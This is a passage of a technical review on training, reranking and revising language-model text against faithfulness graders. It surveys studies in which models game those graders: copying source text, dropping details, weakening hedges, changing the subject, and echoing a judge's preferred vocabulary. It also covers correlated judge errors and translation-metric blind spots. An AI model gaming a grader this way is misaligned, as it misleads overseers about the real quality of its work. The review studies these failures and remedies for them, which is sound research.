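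The problem arises partly because GRPO rewards or penalises an answer as a whole. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and a second has two well-supported sentences in the model's own words and a third that is unsupported. The first answer scores 1 and the second 2/3. Training then makes every sentence of the first answer more likely, including the copied one, and every sentence of the second less likely, including the two well-supported ones. If the second answer had left out its unsupported sentence, it would also have scored 1.

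In a sample of the untrained models' answers, GRPO would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, 76% of the supported, non-empty sentences the model wrote itself, and 59% of the empty ones. These rates give a weak signal for teaching a model to write more reliably.

### Credit only for the model's own sentences

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences separately. Sentence $y_s$ earns

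$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[c(y_s) < \tau]\;\mathbf{1}[g(y_s,q) < \kappa]\;\max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{\ln g(y_s,P)}{\ln \kappa}\right\}$$

where $c$ is the share of its words that are copied, $q$ is the question, $P$ is the set of passages, $g$ is the grader's probability of support, and both thresholds, $\tau$ and $\kappa$, are 0.5. The first factor is zero for a copied sentence and the second is zero for an empty one. The third rises with the grader's confidence, from 0 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.58 at 0.75 and 1 at certainty. The algorithm then compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in the eight answers to that question. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest possible value, so training never reinforces it.

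The researchers trained four models this way and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. The main judge was Gemma-4-31B, which is larger than the reward's grader and from a different model family. According to its judgments, the share of authored sentences without support fell by 38% in the median case, compared with 31–36% for the other methods. The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. None of the models copied more, refused more or wrote emptier answers than before training. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B copied 28.6% of its words on ASQA, wrote 81 words per answer and kept its exact match score at 44.9%.

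Two other held-out graders also rated the authored sentences as better supported, one in all 20 combinations of model and dataset and the other in 19. Removing parts of the method had the expected effects. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B went back to copying, and without the test for empty sentences, its error rate on one of the unfamiliar datasets rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Two human annotators then labelled one random authored sentence from each of 250 pairs of answers by Llama-3.1-8B, without knowing which version of the model had written it. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a reduction of about a quarter. For the same model and dataset, the Gemma judge's figures were 27.9% and 17.4%, a reduction of more than a third. The human sample is small, so the two estimates may be compatible, but the human result is safer to quote.

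People also compared 75 pairs of whole answers and preferred the trained model's answer in 22 cases, the original's in 12, and neither in the rest. Two language-model judges rated the two models' answers about equal in quality. ASC seems to have made the answers somewhat more reliable without making them worse, a smaller improvement than one might expect from the 38% figure.

Because the method rewards a model only for writing, the model will answer questions it ought to decline. On 181 questions that the original model had rightly refused, the judge usually rated the refusal higher. Another weakness is that the copy test matches exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. Pham and colleagues checked whether the trained models exploited this, and in 17 of the 20 cases the models wrote fewer near-copies than before.

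### An earlier experiment with summaries

Three years earlier, Roit, Ferret and colleagues had trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, 2023). The reward combined a KL penalty with the logarithm of an entailment model's probability that the article supported the summary. The table shows the results for the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters.

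| | Before training | Strong KL penalty | Weak KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model judges it supported | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People judge it supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People judge that it covers the important points | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The grader was far more lenient than the human raters, who were told to say no to any slight deviation, but the gap between them hardly grew. With the weak penalty, the grader's figure rose by 31 points and the human figure by 29, so almost all of the improvement was real, as far as the raters could tell. This is the best evidence that training on a faithfulness score can work, and it counts against any claim that such training must end in a Goodhart distortion.

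The summaries lost detail during training. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the grader changed its verdict during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. In 16 it had replaced the main claim with another, in 13 it had made something specific more general, and in 8 it had replaced one person or thing with another. Some summaries changed in more than one way. The raters evidently didn't mind the omissions, since more of them thought the shorter summaries covered what mattered. Leaving a detail out of a one-sentence summary may not make it worse.

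Model size made a large difference. A model with 220 million parameters, trained with the strong penalty, wrote summaries half as long as the human-written ones. The two larger models shortened theirs only slightly.

Of 39 summaries from the trained model that most raters rejected, 28 contained a name, number, place or job title that wasn't in the article, and the grader had accepted most of them. Roit and colleagues suspect that the grader relied on its own knowledge. Training can't remove errors that the grader doesn't penalise, so these will make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

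### Rewards that count only correct claims

A faithfulness reward measures precision, the share of a text's claims that are correct. It ignores recall, the share of the claims the text should include that it does include. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, encountered the same problem when they trained models to answer general questions using a grader that checks each claim against web search results. Rewarding precision alone produced much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact scores as well as fifty and is far easier to write.

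They then took the amount of detail into account, and the model learned to change the subject. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore had three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

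Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the search results support. The first term is nearly precision, the second rewards detail, and the third adds a bonus if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the last two terms.

Across six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while the number of correct facts rose by 23% and overall helpfulness did not decline. Training used a faster reimplementation of the grading method, and the final evaluation used the original, so any errors that both versions miss would make the improvement look larger than it is.

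Rewarding only recall leads to the opposite failure. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, studied rewards based on whether an answer covers a list of required points. Trained models covered more points, but their answers were wordy and contained more unnecessary or false material. On a set of medical questions, their answers beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time. With an added reward for precision, they won 68.0% of the time.

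*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward of 1 if the retrieved evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise, so a model can't make up for an error by adding safe sentences. But deleting one doubtful claim can raise the reward from 0 to 1, so the incentive to say less may be even stronger. The method relies on a KL penalty to preserve good answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared in advance. It also rewards general quality and format, and penalises excessive length.

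A model could also exploit the grader through its citations. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical reasoning system, limits how much evidence the model may retrieve, because the model could otherwise cite so many observations for each claim that one would be likely to support the claim trivially.

Training on a faithfulness score does not always cause problems. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trained a model that searches for information, rewarding it when its reasoning was faithful to what it found. Faithfulness and answer accuracy both improved, although on general questions the answers did not reliably follow more closely from the reasoning. The questions had known answers, so empty or evasive replies were easy to detect, whereas an edit to an encyclopedia article seldom has a single correct version to check against.

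### What carries over to editing

These experiments show that rewarding supported claims encourages copying and omission, but they don't directly show that it encourages a model to reword "was associated with" as "reduces". None of them trained a copy-editing model and counted the claims it changed. In question answering, there is no earlier version of the text for the model to alter.

Copying is also much less of a problem in editing. An editor that returns the source unchanged has failed to edit it, but gets full marks for support and leaves its claims intact. Omission is the more serious risk, because a support reward doesn't penalise it. In one example from Roit and colleagues, the summary at first reported that Afghan forces had repelled a Taliban advance on Kunduz, "officials say". Later in training, the summary was that Afghan forces had been battling Taliban insurgents in the city,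 with no mention of officials, and the grader now accepted it. The new version makes a weaker claim about the fighting, but it omits the attribution, like the drug edit that drops "its maker reported".

The measurements in the ASC study would miss many edits of this kind. For example, the study's rule would classify the sentence "In a 2019 trial of 212 adults, the drug reduced relapses, its maker reported" as copied, because nine of its fourteen words form an unbroken run from the source. The error rate for authored sentences would therefore exclude it. The grader also accepted authored sentences more often when they were closer to the passages, from 74.8% of the least similar third to 91.4% of the most similar third. Closer sentences may contain fewer errors, but changing one important verb also leaves a sentence very close to its source.

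A model can also weaken a passage's hedge without the judge marking the sentence as an error. In one of the study's sample questions, about irritable bowel syndrome, a passage says that the exact cause is unknown and that the condition "is believed to be due to" several factors. The ASC-trained model wrote that it "can also be caused by" three of them, and the judge counted the sentence as supported. The model's answer did begin by saying that the causes are unknown, and a single example can't show that training caused the change. But the judge was likely to miss such a change, because its rule counted a sentence as an error only when the judge was almost completely certain that the passages didn't support it.

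ASC would be a bad reward for training a copy-editing model. It gives no credit for leaving a sentence unchanged, so the model would have a reason to reword sentences that needed no change, and rewording can introduce errors. An editing reward would have to give full credit for leaving a sound sentence alone and check whether the edited text keeps all of the source's content.

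## Does the same thing happen when text is only reranked or revised?

Reranking and revision can also raise a score without improving the text, even though neither changes the model that writes it. The best evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have compared automatic scores with detailed human ratings. Translation is a useful test case because a translation should make the same claims as its source, not just claims the source supports. The evidence on revision is thinner and mostly older. Several studies of translations, summaries and essays address related questions, but none of them optimised encyclopedia-style edits against a faithfulness grader and then had people check the claims.

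### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation model assigns probabilities to words, and a decoding method turns those probabilities into a sentence. Ordinary methods look for a probable sentence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word at every step, and beam search keeps several partial sentences going at once. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead picks the candidate that most resembles the model's other candidates:

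1. The model writes a set of translations of the same sentence, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. An automatic grader compares each candidate with every other, treating the other one as if it were a correct human translation.
3. Software averages the scores that each candidate receives.
4. The candidate with the highest average becomes the output.

In symbols, the chosen translation is

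$$y^* = \underset{h \in C}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h')$$

where $x$ is the source, $C$ is the set of candidates and $u$ is the grader's score. Translation researchers call their graders metrics. Most metrics score overall quality, including fluency, and not faithfulness alone.

MBR decoding can choose an inaccurate version even with a good metric if most of the candidates share a mistake. Suppose a model rewrites the drug sentence 20 times. In 12 versions the drug "reduces" relapses, and in the other 8, which are faithful, it "was associated with" fewer relapses. If the metric scores a pair of versions 1 when they make the same claim and 0.5 when they don't, each "reduces" version averages 0.8 and each faithful version averages 0.7, so the method picks "reduces". Some metrics also use the source, which should help, but others compare only the candidates.

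Quality estimation (QE) decoding is a simpler method in which a translation metric scores each candidate directly against the source. It is best-of-n with that metric as the grader.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the method to look for blind spots in COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. They trained one model to translate German to English and another to translate English to German, and sampled 100 candidate translations per sentence. Then they used different metrics to choose among the candidates and counted how many numbers were wrong in the chosen translations.

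When the metric was BLEU or chrF++, which count shared words or letter sequences, 4.4% and 4.6% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% and 16.6% for two versions of COMET. All the metrics were used to choose from the same kind of candidates, so the difference comes from the metric. In one case, the year a musician called Green left his band was 1970 in the source, but COMET selected a candidate with 1980, even though most candidates had the right year.

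To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct translations and measured how far the COMET score fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 points on average, changing a person's name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. The scores of two good human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111. Harmless differences in wording therefore changed the score about three times as much as a wrong number did, so a translation with the wrong year could easily outscore a correct one because of its wording.

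This also explains why COMET had done well in an earlier test, in which it mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. A metric can pass such a test even if it penalises the error only very slightly, because the two translations differ in little else. In a pool of 100 candidates that differ in many ways, other differences can outweigh that small penalty. The same caution applies to any grader tested only on pairs of texts with a single planted error.

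Retraining COMET helped only partly. The researchers added about 61,000 examples with corrupted numbers or names to its training data and gave them lower scores. The match between numbers in the source and in the chosen translations rose from 90.3% to 92.7% for German to English, and from 89.1% to 90.2% for English to German. Ordinary beam search reached about 96% in both directions. The study covers one metric and one pair of languages, and current translation models probably produce fewer candidates with wrong numbers.

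### Better scores without better translations

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) provides the most thorough comparison with human ratings. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, wrote 128 candidates for each source segment. The researchers used each of 17 metrics separately to choose among them, and scored the results with the other metrics as well.

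On every metric, the translations selected with that metric scored best, and much of the gain also appeared on related metrics. Selecting with MetricX, a neural metric that predicts an error score, lowered the average MetricX score from 1.58 with greedy decoding to 0.66. Scores on two other neural metrics, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL, also rose above those for greedy decoding, by 3.2 and 2.2 points, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3. An operator who used only neural metrics as held-out graders would have seen consistent improvement.

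Human raters, however, did not generally score translations selected by a single metric better than those from greedy decoding. They marked the errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs (English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English). The errors added up to a score from 0 to 25, where 0 is best. Selection by a single metric was significantly worse than greedy decoding in four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English. Raters scored the translations chosen by MetricX-QE, a version that needs no reference translation, worse than the greedy ones, while six other neural metrics scored them better.

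Selecting by several metrics at once worked better. The software ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. The best ensemble used all the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including those that count shared words. It was significantly better than greedy decoding overall and had the best human ratings in every language pair except English to Hindi.

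Averaging ranks makes it hard for one metric's error to decide the result. With three metrics, a candidate ranked 0 by one and 60 by the other two averages 40, so it loses to a candidate ranked 15 by all three. This works only if the metrics have different errors, since a candidate that all three overrate will still win.

### Accuracy and fluency

Kovacs and colleagues report that selecting translations by a single metric generally made them more fluent in the widely used languages but less accurate in most language pairs. The table shows average error scores by type of text for German and Chinese, where lower is better.

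| Text | Accuracy: greedy | Accuracy: MetricX | Accuracy: ensemble | Fluency: greedy | Fluency: MetricX | Fluency: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 0.65 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| English to German, user reviews | 2.32 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| English to German, social media | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| English to German, speech | 1.77 | 2.44 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
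| Chinese to English, news | 3.03 | 3.21 | 3.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 1.23 | 2.36 | 1.35 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.38 | 2.19 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

MetricX's choices were less accurate than the greedy translations in six of the seven rows, but more fluent in only three. Accuracy therefore fell more consistently than fluency rose, and sometimes without any gain in fluency. The ensemble was more accurate than greedy decoding in four rows and slightly less accurate in three. An ensemble of only MetricX and MetricX-QE had more accuracy errors than greedy decoding in five rows, which fits the idea that combining closely related metrics offers little protection. Many of these differences could be due to chance, because each row covers only part of the 400 segments.

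One of the errors came from a Chinese customer's account of phoning to ask whether an order had shipped. The seller said it hadn't, but that it could go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation containing the phrase "don't have it in stock yet". The sentence reads naturally, and XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect 1.000, but the seller never said the item was out of stock. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored it below the greedy translation, and the best ensemble did not select it.

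The same example shows a weakness in the human ratings. The rater penalised one translation for saying that the item "is not yet ready" but not another that said it "was not ready yet". Each translation had only one rater, so nobody can tell how often this happened.

Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came largely from fluency, and that newer models already write fluently without selection. If so, the net effect of selection would get worse as models improve, because there would be less to fix and the metric's errors would remain. They didn't repeat the experiment with an older model to test this.

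### When the metric is a language model

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with two language models trained to judge text, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. The translation model Tower wrote 20 candidates for each Chinese sentence, and each judge chose among them by MBR decoding. Higher is better in every column, including those with negative scores.

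| Who chose | Prometheus 2 score | InstructScore score | COMET score | chrF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (greedy decoding) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

Each judge strongly preferred its own choices to the greedy translations and slightly preferred the other judge's. COMET and chrF scored both sets lower than the greedy translations. People didn't rate these translations, so the table shows that the graders disagree but doesn't establish that quality fell. Both judges are small and dated by 2026 standards.

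Pombal and colleagues compared individual translations selected using COMET with the greedy translations of the same sentences. COMET and chrF agreed for most sentences on whether the new translation was better, but in about a third of cases COMET's score rose while chrF's fell. Even translations whose chrF score hadn't changed gained almost 2 COMET points on average. COMET's scores diverged similarly from human ratings, although that comparison was between different translation systems.

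Their remedy corrects the reported score. It learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations chosen without COMET. For a translation chosen using COMET, it reports the predicted score instead of the real one. In most language pairs, this ranked systems more accurately than leading metrics did. But like the statistical correction for the optimiser's curse, it leaves the chosen text unchanged.

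### Reranking summaries for faithfulness

Unlike the translation metrics, which measure general quality, the graders in *X-FACTOR* (Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2022) measure faithfulness. The summarisation model Pegasus wrote several one-sentence summaries of each BBC article. The researchers kept the summary that a given grader scored highest, then scored it with six other graders.

Reranking with FactCC raised FactCC's own average score from 32.6 to 45.1, but no other grader's average changed by more than 0.7 points. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it raised FactCC's score from 42.5 to 65.1 and the three other graders' scores by between 1 and 4 points. Chaudhury and colleagues take the shared gains as a sign of real improvement. They may be right, but nobody rated the reranked summaries, and in translation, agreement among related metrics was a poor substitute for human ratings.

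They also used FactCC to choose the training data for a new summarisation model. This raised the FactCC score on the BBC articles by about as much as reranking did. The score from another grader, FactGraph, rose from 19.3 to 24.0, while the score from an entailment grader fell from 75.9 to 66.7. An operator with only one of these two as a held-out grader would have concluded that faithfulness had improved or worsened depending on which one it was.

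One of the paper's examples contains the same kind of drift as the drug sentence. An article on South Sudan reports that United Nations officials rarely use the words "genocide" and "ethnic cleansing", but now say that "potentially both could envelop" the country. The summary that FactCC selected says the civil war "has been described as" both. The paper presents this summary as supported by the article. It notes that the summary leaves out who is speaking, but doesn't mention that a warning about what could happen has become a description of what is happening.

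The paper prints only extracts from the article, so the rest of the article might contain a stronger statement. One example also can't show that FactCC favours such changes. Still, the original Pegasus summary had invented a comparison with the Second World War, and the selected one looks so much better that a reader could easily miss that "potentially" is gone.

### Revising essays for a higher grade

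Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested a revision loop on 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a language model, the judge, graded the essay from 1 to 10 using a scoring guide that covered grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay. The loop ran for five rounds, once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4.

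Three people then graded each version using the same guide. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar grades. After that, the judge's grades rose and stayed high, while the human grades levelled off and fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. With GPT-4, the judge's grades were also too high, but the human grades were rising again in the later rounds.

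The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. With GPT-3.5, the judge's grades diverged from the human grades when the judge and author saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles fall for the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but this can't be the whole explanation. When they had GPT-3.5 grade each essay separately, without the earlier conversation, its grades stayed close to the human ones. The model could apparently judge the finished essays reasonably well, but not after following the revisions. It may have been giving credit for changes it had asked for, though the experiment didn't test this.

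An operator can therefore run a simple check by having a fresh session of the grader score only the source and the final edit. This would not catch errors that the grader misses in every session.

The experiment measured the quality of the essays, not whether they kept their original claims. The raters graded one essay at a time for grammar, depth, detail and style, so their grades can't show whether the author model invented a detail about the applicant's life to make the writing more vivid. The experiment also used few essays, and both models are several generations old.

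Newer work hasn't settled whether the effect persists. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, selection and prompt revision, but it runs no new experiments with language models and still cites studies from 2024 for revision within a conversation. It does describe a recent case in which software repeatedly revised a model's instructions in a production system for finding defects. One revision raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which studied training instead of revision, reports that a judge accepted more of a model's mathematical answers in three of five runs, although the answers were correct no more often.

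### Correcting unfaithful summaries

Revision can also make a text more faithful. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) used one language model as both critic and editor of news summaries. The critic scored each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the editor rewrote any summary that scored below 5. This repeated until the summary scored 5 or five rounds had passed. Each step ran in a separate session, so the critic had no access to the editor's reasoning or the earlier versions.

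The researchers measured the gains with three older graders that had no part in the loop. The size of the improvement depended on the grader:

| Grader | Original summaries | After editing by Mixtral 8x7B | After editing by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 2.43 | 3.50 | 3.64 |
| DAE (entailment) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| FactCC (fine-tuned) | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

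QAFactEval scores also tended to rise from one round to the next. Llama was the better editor by that measure, but its summaries showed almost no improvement on DAE.

People checked a small part of the work, in which GPT-4 was both critic and editor. On 100 summaries, their average rating for consistency with the article rose from 3.47 to 3.73 after editing, so some of the gain was real. In a larger check of 292 edited summaries, they judged 203 consistent and 89, nearly a third, inconsistent under the best of three prompts. The loop was designed to stop only when the critic passed the summary or the rounds ran out. The paper doesn't say how many of the 89 had received a 5 from the critic, so the result doesn't show how often the critic passed inconsistent summaries. People also didn't rate the summaries after each round, which would have shown whether later rounds helped.

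In one failure the paper describes, the original summary was about a Russian bill on issuing passports. Over three rounds, the editor changed the subject to passports for Ukrainians, and the QAFactEval score fell from 3.86 after the first round to 1.53 after the last. The critic then labelled the summary faithful, which ended the loop.

The separate sessions may explain the better results, since Pan and colleagues saw inflated grades mainly when judge and author shared a history, but the two studies also differ in their models and tasks. Lee and colleagues also tried running critic and editor in a single session, and report a much lower "editing success rate". That rate is the share of faulty summaries that the model changed at all, whether or not the change was correct, so we can't tell from it whether sharing a session made the critic more lenient.

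## Can several graders, stricter graders or tighter editing rules prevent it?

Each of these remedies makes altered claims less common, but none prevents them all. Several graders may miss the same changes, strict graders still pass some altered claims, and models don't reliably follow a rule to leave hedges unchanged.

### Several graders

The grader in the earlier filtering example passed 20 of 100 claim-altering edits and 855 of 900 sound ones. Suppose the operator adds a second grader with the same error rates and publishes only the edits that both pass. If the graders err independently, about 4 claim-altering edits get through, and the escape rate falls from 2.3% to 0.5%. The second grader also rejects another 43 sound edits. If the two graders make exactly the same mistakes, all 20 claim-altering edits still get through.

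Averaging several graders' scores, as in the translation experiment, has the same limit. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's error as

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\big[1+(K-1)\bar{\rho}\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of judges, $\epsilon$ is each judge's error rate and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the correlation is 0, ten judges cut the variance to a tenth. If it is 0.2, ten judges are worth only 3.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only five.

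Real panels look much like the second case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten language-model judges supplied about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel had about 2.2 effective votes and finds that judges beyond the fifth add almost nothing. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* was 89.61% accurate, 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge.

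Combining graders from different companies gives limited protection because their models can share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges from different model families still shared errors when they used the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 answers on which a cheaper type of automated judge was confidently wrong. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three large language models was the same wrong one. Some of these panels judged general answer quality, so the figures may not carry over to faithfulness.

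An operator who wants complementary graders should compare them on edits, because agreement on finished texts is a poor guide to agreement on edits. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, compared two models that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. The models' rankings of 198 original papers had a correlation of 0.60, but their rankings of different edits to the same paper had an average correlation of 0.05.

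### An early test on factual summaries

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the sample of text it learns from. For each of three tasks, the researchers fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model, which gave them 25 reward models per size. They combined these in groups of five, taken either from five different copies or from five fine-tunings of the same copy.

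The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often gave their highest scores to different texts. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post, they made the same choice 57% of the time if they came from the same copy and 40% if they came from different ones. Greater diversity also gave better results. With 64 candidates, a still larger reward model rated the chosen summary above an unselected one 85.3% of the time when a single model chose it, 87.3% when a group from one copy did, and 90.0% when a group from different copies did.

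The factual task went less well. Here entailment models served as the reward models for training a summariser of BBC articles, much as in the experiment by Roit and colleagues. The groups did only slightly better than single models, and it made little difference whether their members came from one copy or several. All five members rewarded writing less. Summaries quickly got shorter during training and contained a smaller share of numbers. A summariser trained this way would probably drop "2019" and "212" from the drug sentence early on.

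Adding a sixth support grader wouldn't help, because support graders don't detect omissions. To penalise the missing numbers, the group would need a grader that measures something else, such as coverage of the source.

No person rated any of these results. The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the smaller ones, so it may have made the same errors. On the other two tasks, Eisenstein and colleagues also used a prompted language model as a judge, and it detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

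### Learning only from cases where graders agree

Ye and colleagues train a summariser on pairs of similar summaries, dropping every pair on which an entailment grader and an embedding grader disagree. That removed 27–37% of the pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. On BBC articles, the training raised the AlignScore of BART, an older and smaller summariser, from 61.9 to 86.6, and that of Llama 3.2 from 86.1 to 88.7. A single grader was less dependable. In one setting, training GPT-J with the entailment grader alone lowered its AlignScore from 59.7 to 54.1, while using both graders raised it to 71.7. Dropping the disputed pairs improved the score in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other five.

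Automated graders, not people, judged these gains in faithfulness too: AlignScore, FactCC and a ChatGPT model that counted types of error. When the same ChatGPT model compared overall quality, it rated the summaries written before this training as better in seven of eight comparisons, mainly because they had more detail. AlignScore couldn't have detected the loss of detail because, like both training graders, it doesn't penalise omissions.

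Dropping disputed pairs also removes examples that could help prevent claim drift. Suppose one summary says "was associated with" and the other says "reduced". If the entailment grader scores the first higher and the embedding grader scores the second slightly higher, the method discards the pair, and the model learns nothing from it about hedges. A publishing filter that requires both graders to approve would make better use of the disagreement, because it would block the edit.

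### Checking in both directions, and claim by claim

A two-way check tests whether the source and the edit support each other, as they must if they are equivalent. A claim-by-claim check lists each claim in the source with its strength, scope and speaker, finds the matching claim in the edit, and reports any difference. The table applies both checks to the drug sentence.

| Edit | Source supports edit? | Edit supports source? | Claim-by-claim result |
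|---|---|---|---|
| "Its maker reported that the drug was associated with fewer relapses in a 2019 trial of 212 adults." | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| "In a 2019 trial of 212 adults, the drug reduced relapses, its maker reported." | No | Yes | Association became cause |
| "In a 2019 trial, the drug was associated with fewer relapses, its maker reported." | Yes | No | Number of adults missing |
| "In a 2019 trial of 212 adults, the drug was associated with fewer relapses." | Only if the reader trusts the maker | No | Speaker missing |

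The second row shows why the reverse check can't replace the forward one. If the drug reduced relapses, it was also associated with fewer of them, so the overclaim passes the reverse check. In general, the forward check catches claims that got stronger, and the reverse check catches claims that got weaker or disappeared.

Requiring both would reject the third edit as well as the fourth, along with most useful tightening. Comparing claims one by one lets the operator be more selective, for example by allowing an edit to drop the sample size but never the speaker.

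The weak point is the list of claims. If the model that compiles it records the source's finding as "the drug reduced relapses", the faulty edit will match the list. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), which describes a workflow for writing scientific papers with language models, therefore proposes that a person approve the list and check that it is complete. The researchers haven't yet measured how well this works. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If a source makes five claims and each comparison has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a difference, the check will reject nearly 10% of sound edits.

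People also disagree about whether a rewrite has changed a claim's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged rewrites of scientific claims, some of which inserted just one word. They found the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of judgements, but one researcher saw a change in only 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. However a strict grader scores such cases, some careful readers will disagree.

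### A checker for strength and scope

Yang and Wang needed edits that changed only a paper's presentation, so they built a checker to enforce this. The language model GPT-6-Luna wrote up to 24 rewrites for each of 200 papers. Each rewrite replaced one paragraph with a version meant to be more convincing to reviewers. The instructions included the line "Claim strength is frozen" and required the model to keep every hedge and intensifier exactly as written.

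Each rewrite then had to pass two checks. A program compared the numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables in the two versions. A second model, GPT-6.1-Sol, compared their meaning and was instructed to reject any edit that changed a claim's strength, scope or attribution, or turned an aim into an achievement. Of 4,712 rewrites, 90.9% passed the program's check and 70.5% passed both. About a fifth of the rewrites therefore kept all their numbers and citations but failed on meaning, even though the writer had been told not to change the claims. Some of those rejections may have been mistaken.

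The checker caught all 20 altered claims, hedges, attributions and aims that the researchers planted. It had the original beside the edit and instructions to look for exactly these changes, which may explain why it did much better than the judges that missed 79% of removed hedges. With only 20 planted changes, a checker that misses up to 14% of such changes could also plausibly catch them all.

Claude Opus 5.5, made by a different company from the first checker, rechecked 1,323 items and agreed with the first checker on 86.6% of them. Two checkers that passed items at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 68%. Most of the disagreements were items that the first checker rejected and Claude accepted, roughly 150 in all. Nobody examined these, so the number of sound edits the first checker rejected is unknown.

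One of the researchers examined the 30 items that the first checker had passed and Claude had rejected, and found 13 of them invalid. Eight had changed a claim or its strength, and most of the others were incoherent. The 13 are 1.3% of the 1,002 rechecked items that the first checker had passed. This figure excludes any errors that both checkers missed.

The same researcher also audited 20 approved rewrites and 59 combinations of rewrites, without knowing their scores, and judged all of them valid. With samples this small, the true error rate could still be as high as 13.9% for the rewrites and 5.0% for the combinations. The study used the checker only as a filter. It didn't train a model to satisfy the checker or have one revise a text until it passed, so it doesn't show how reliable the checker would be in either case.

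### Small edits, checked separately

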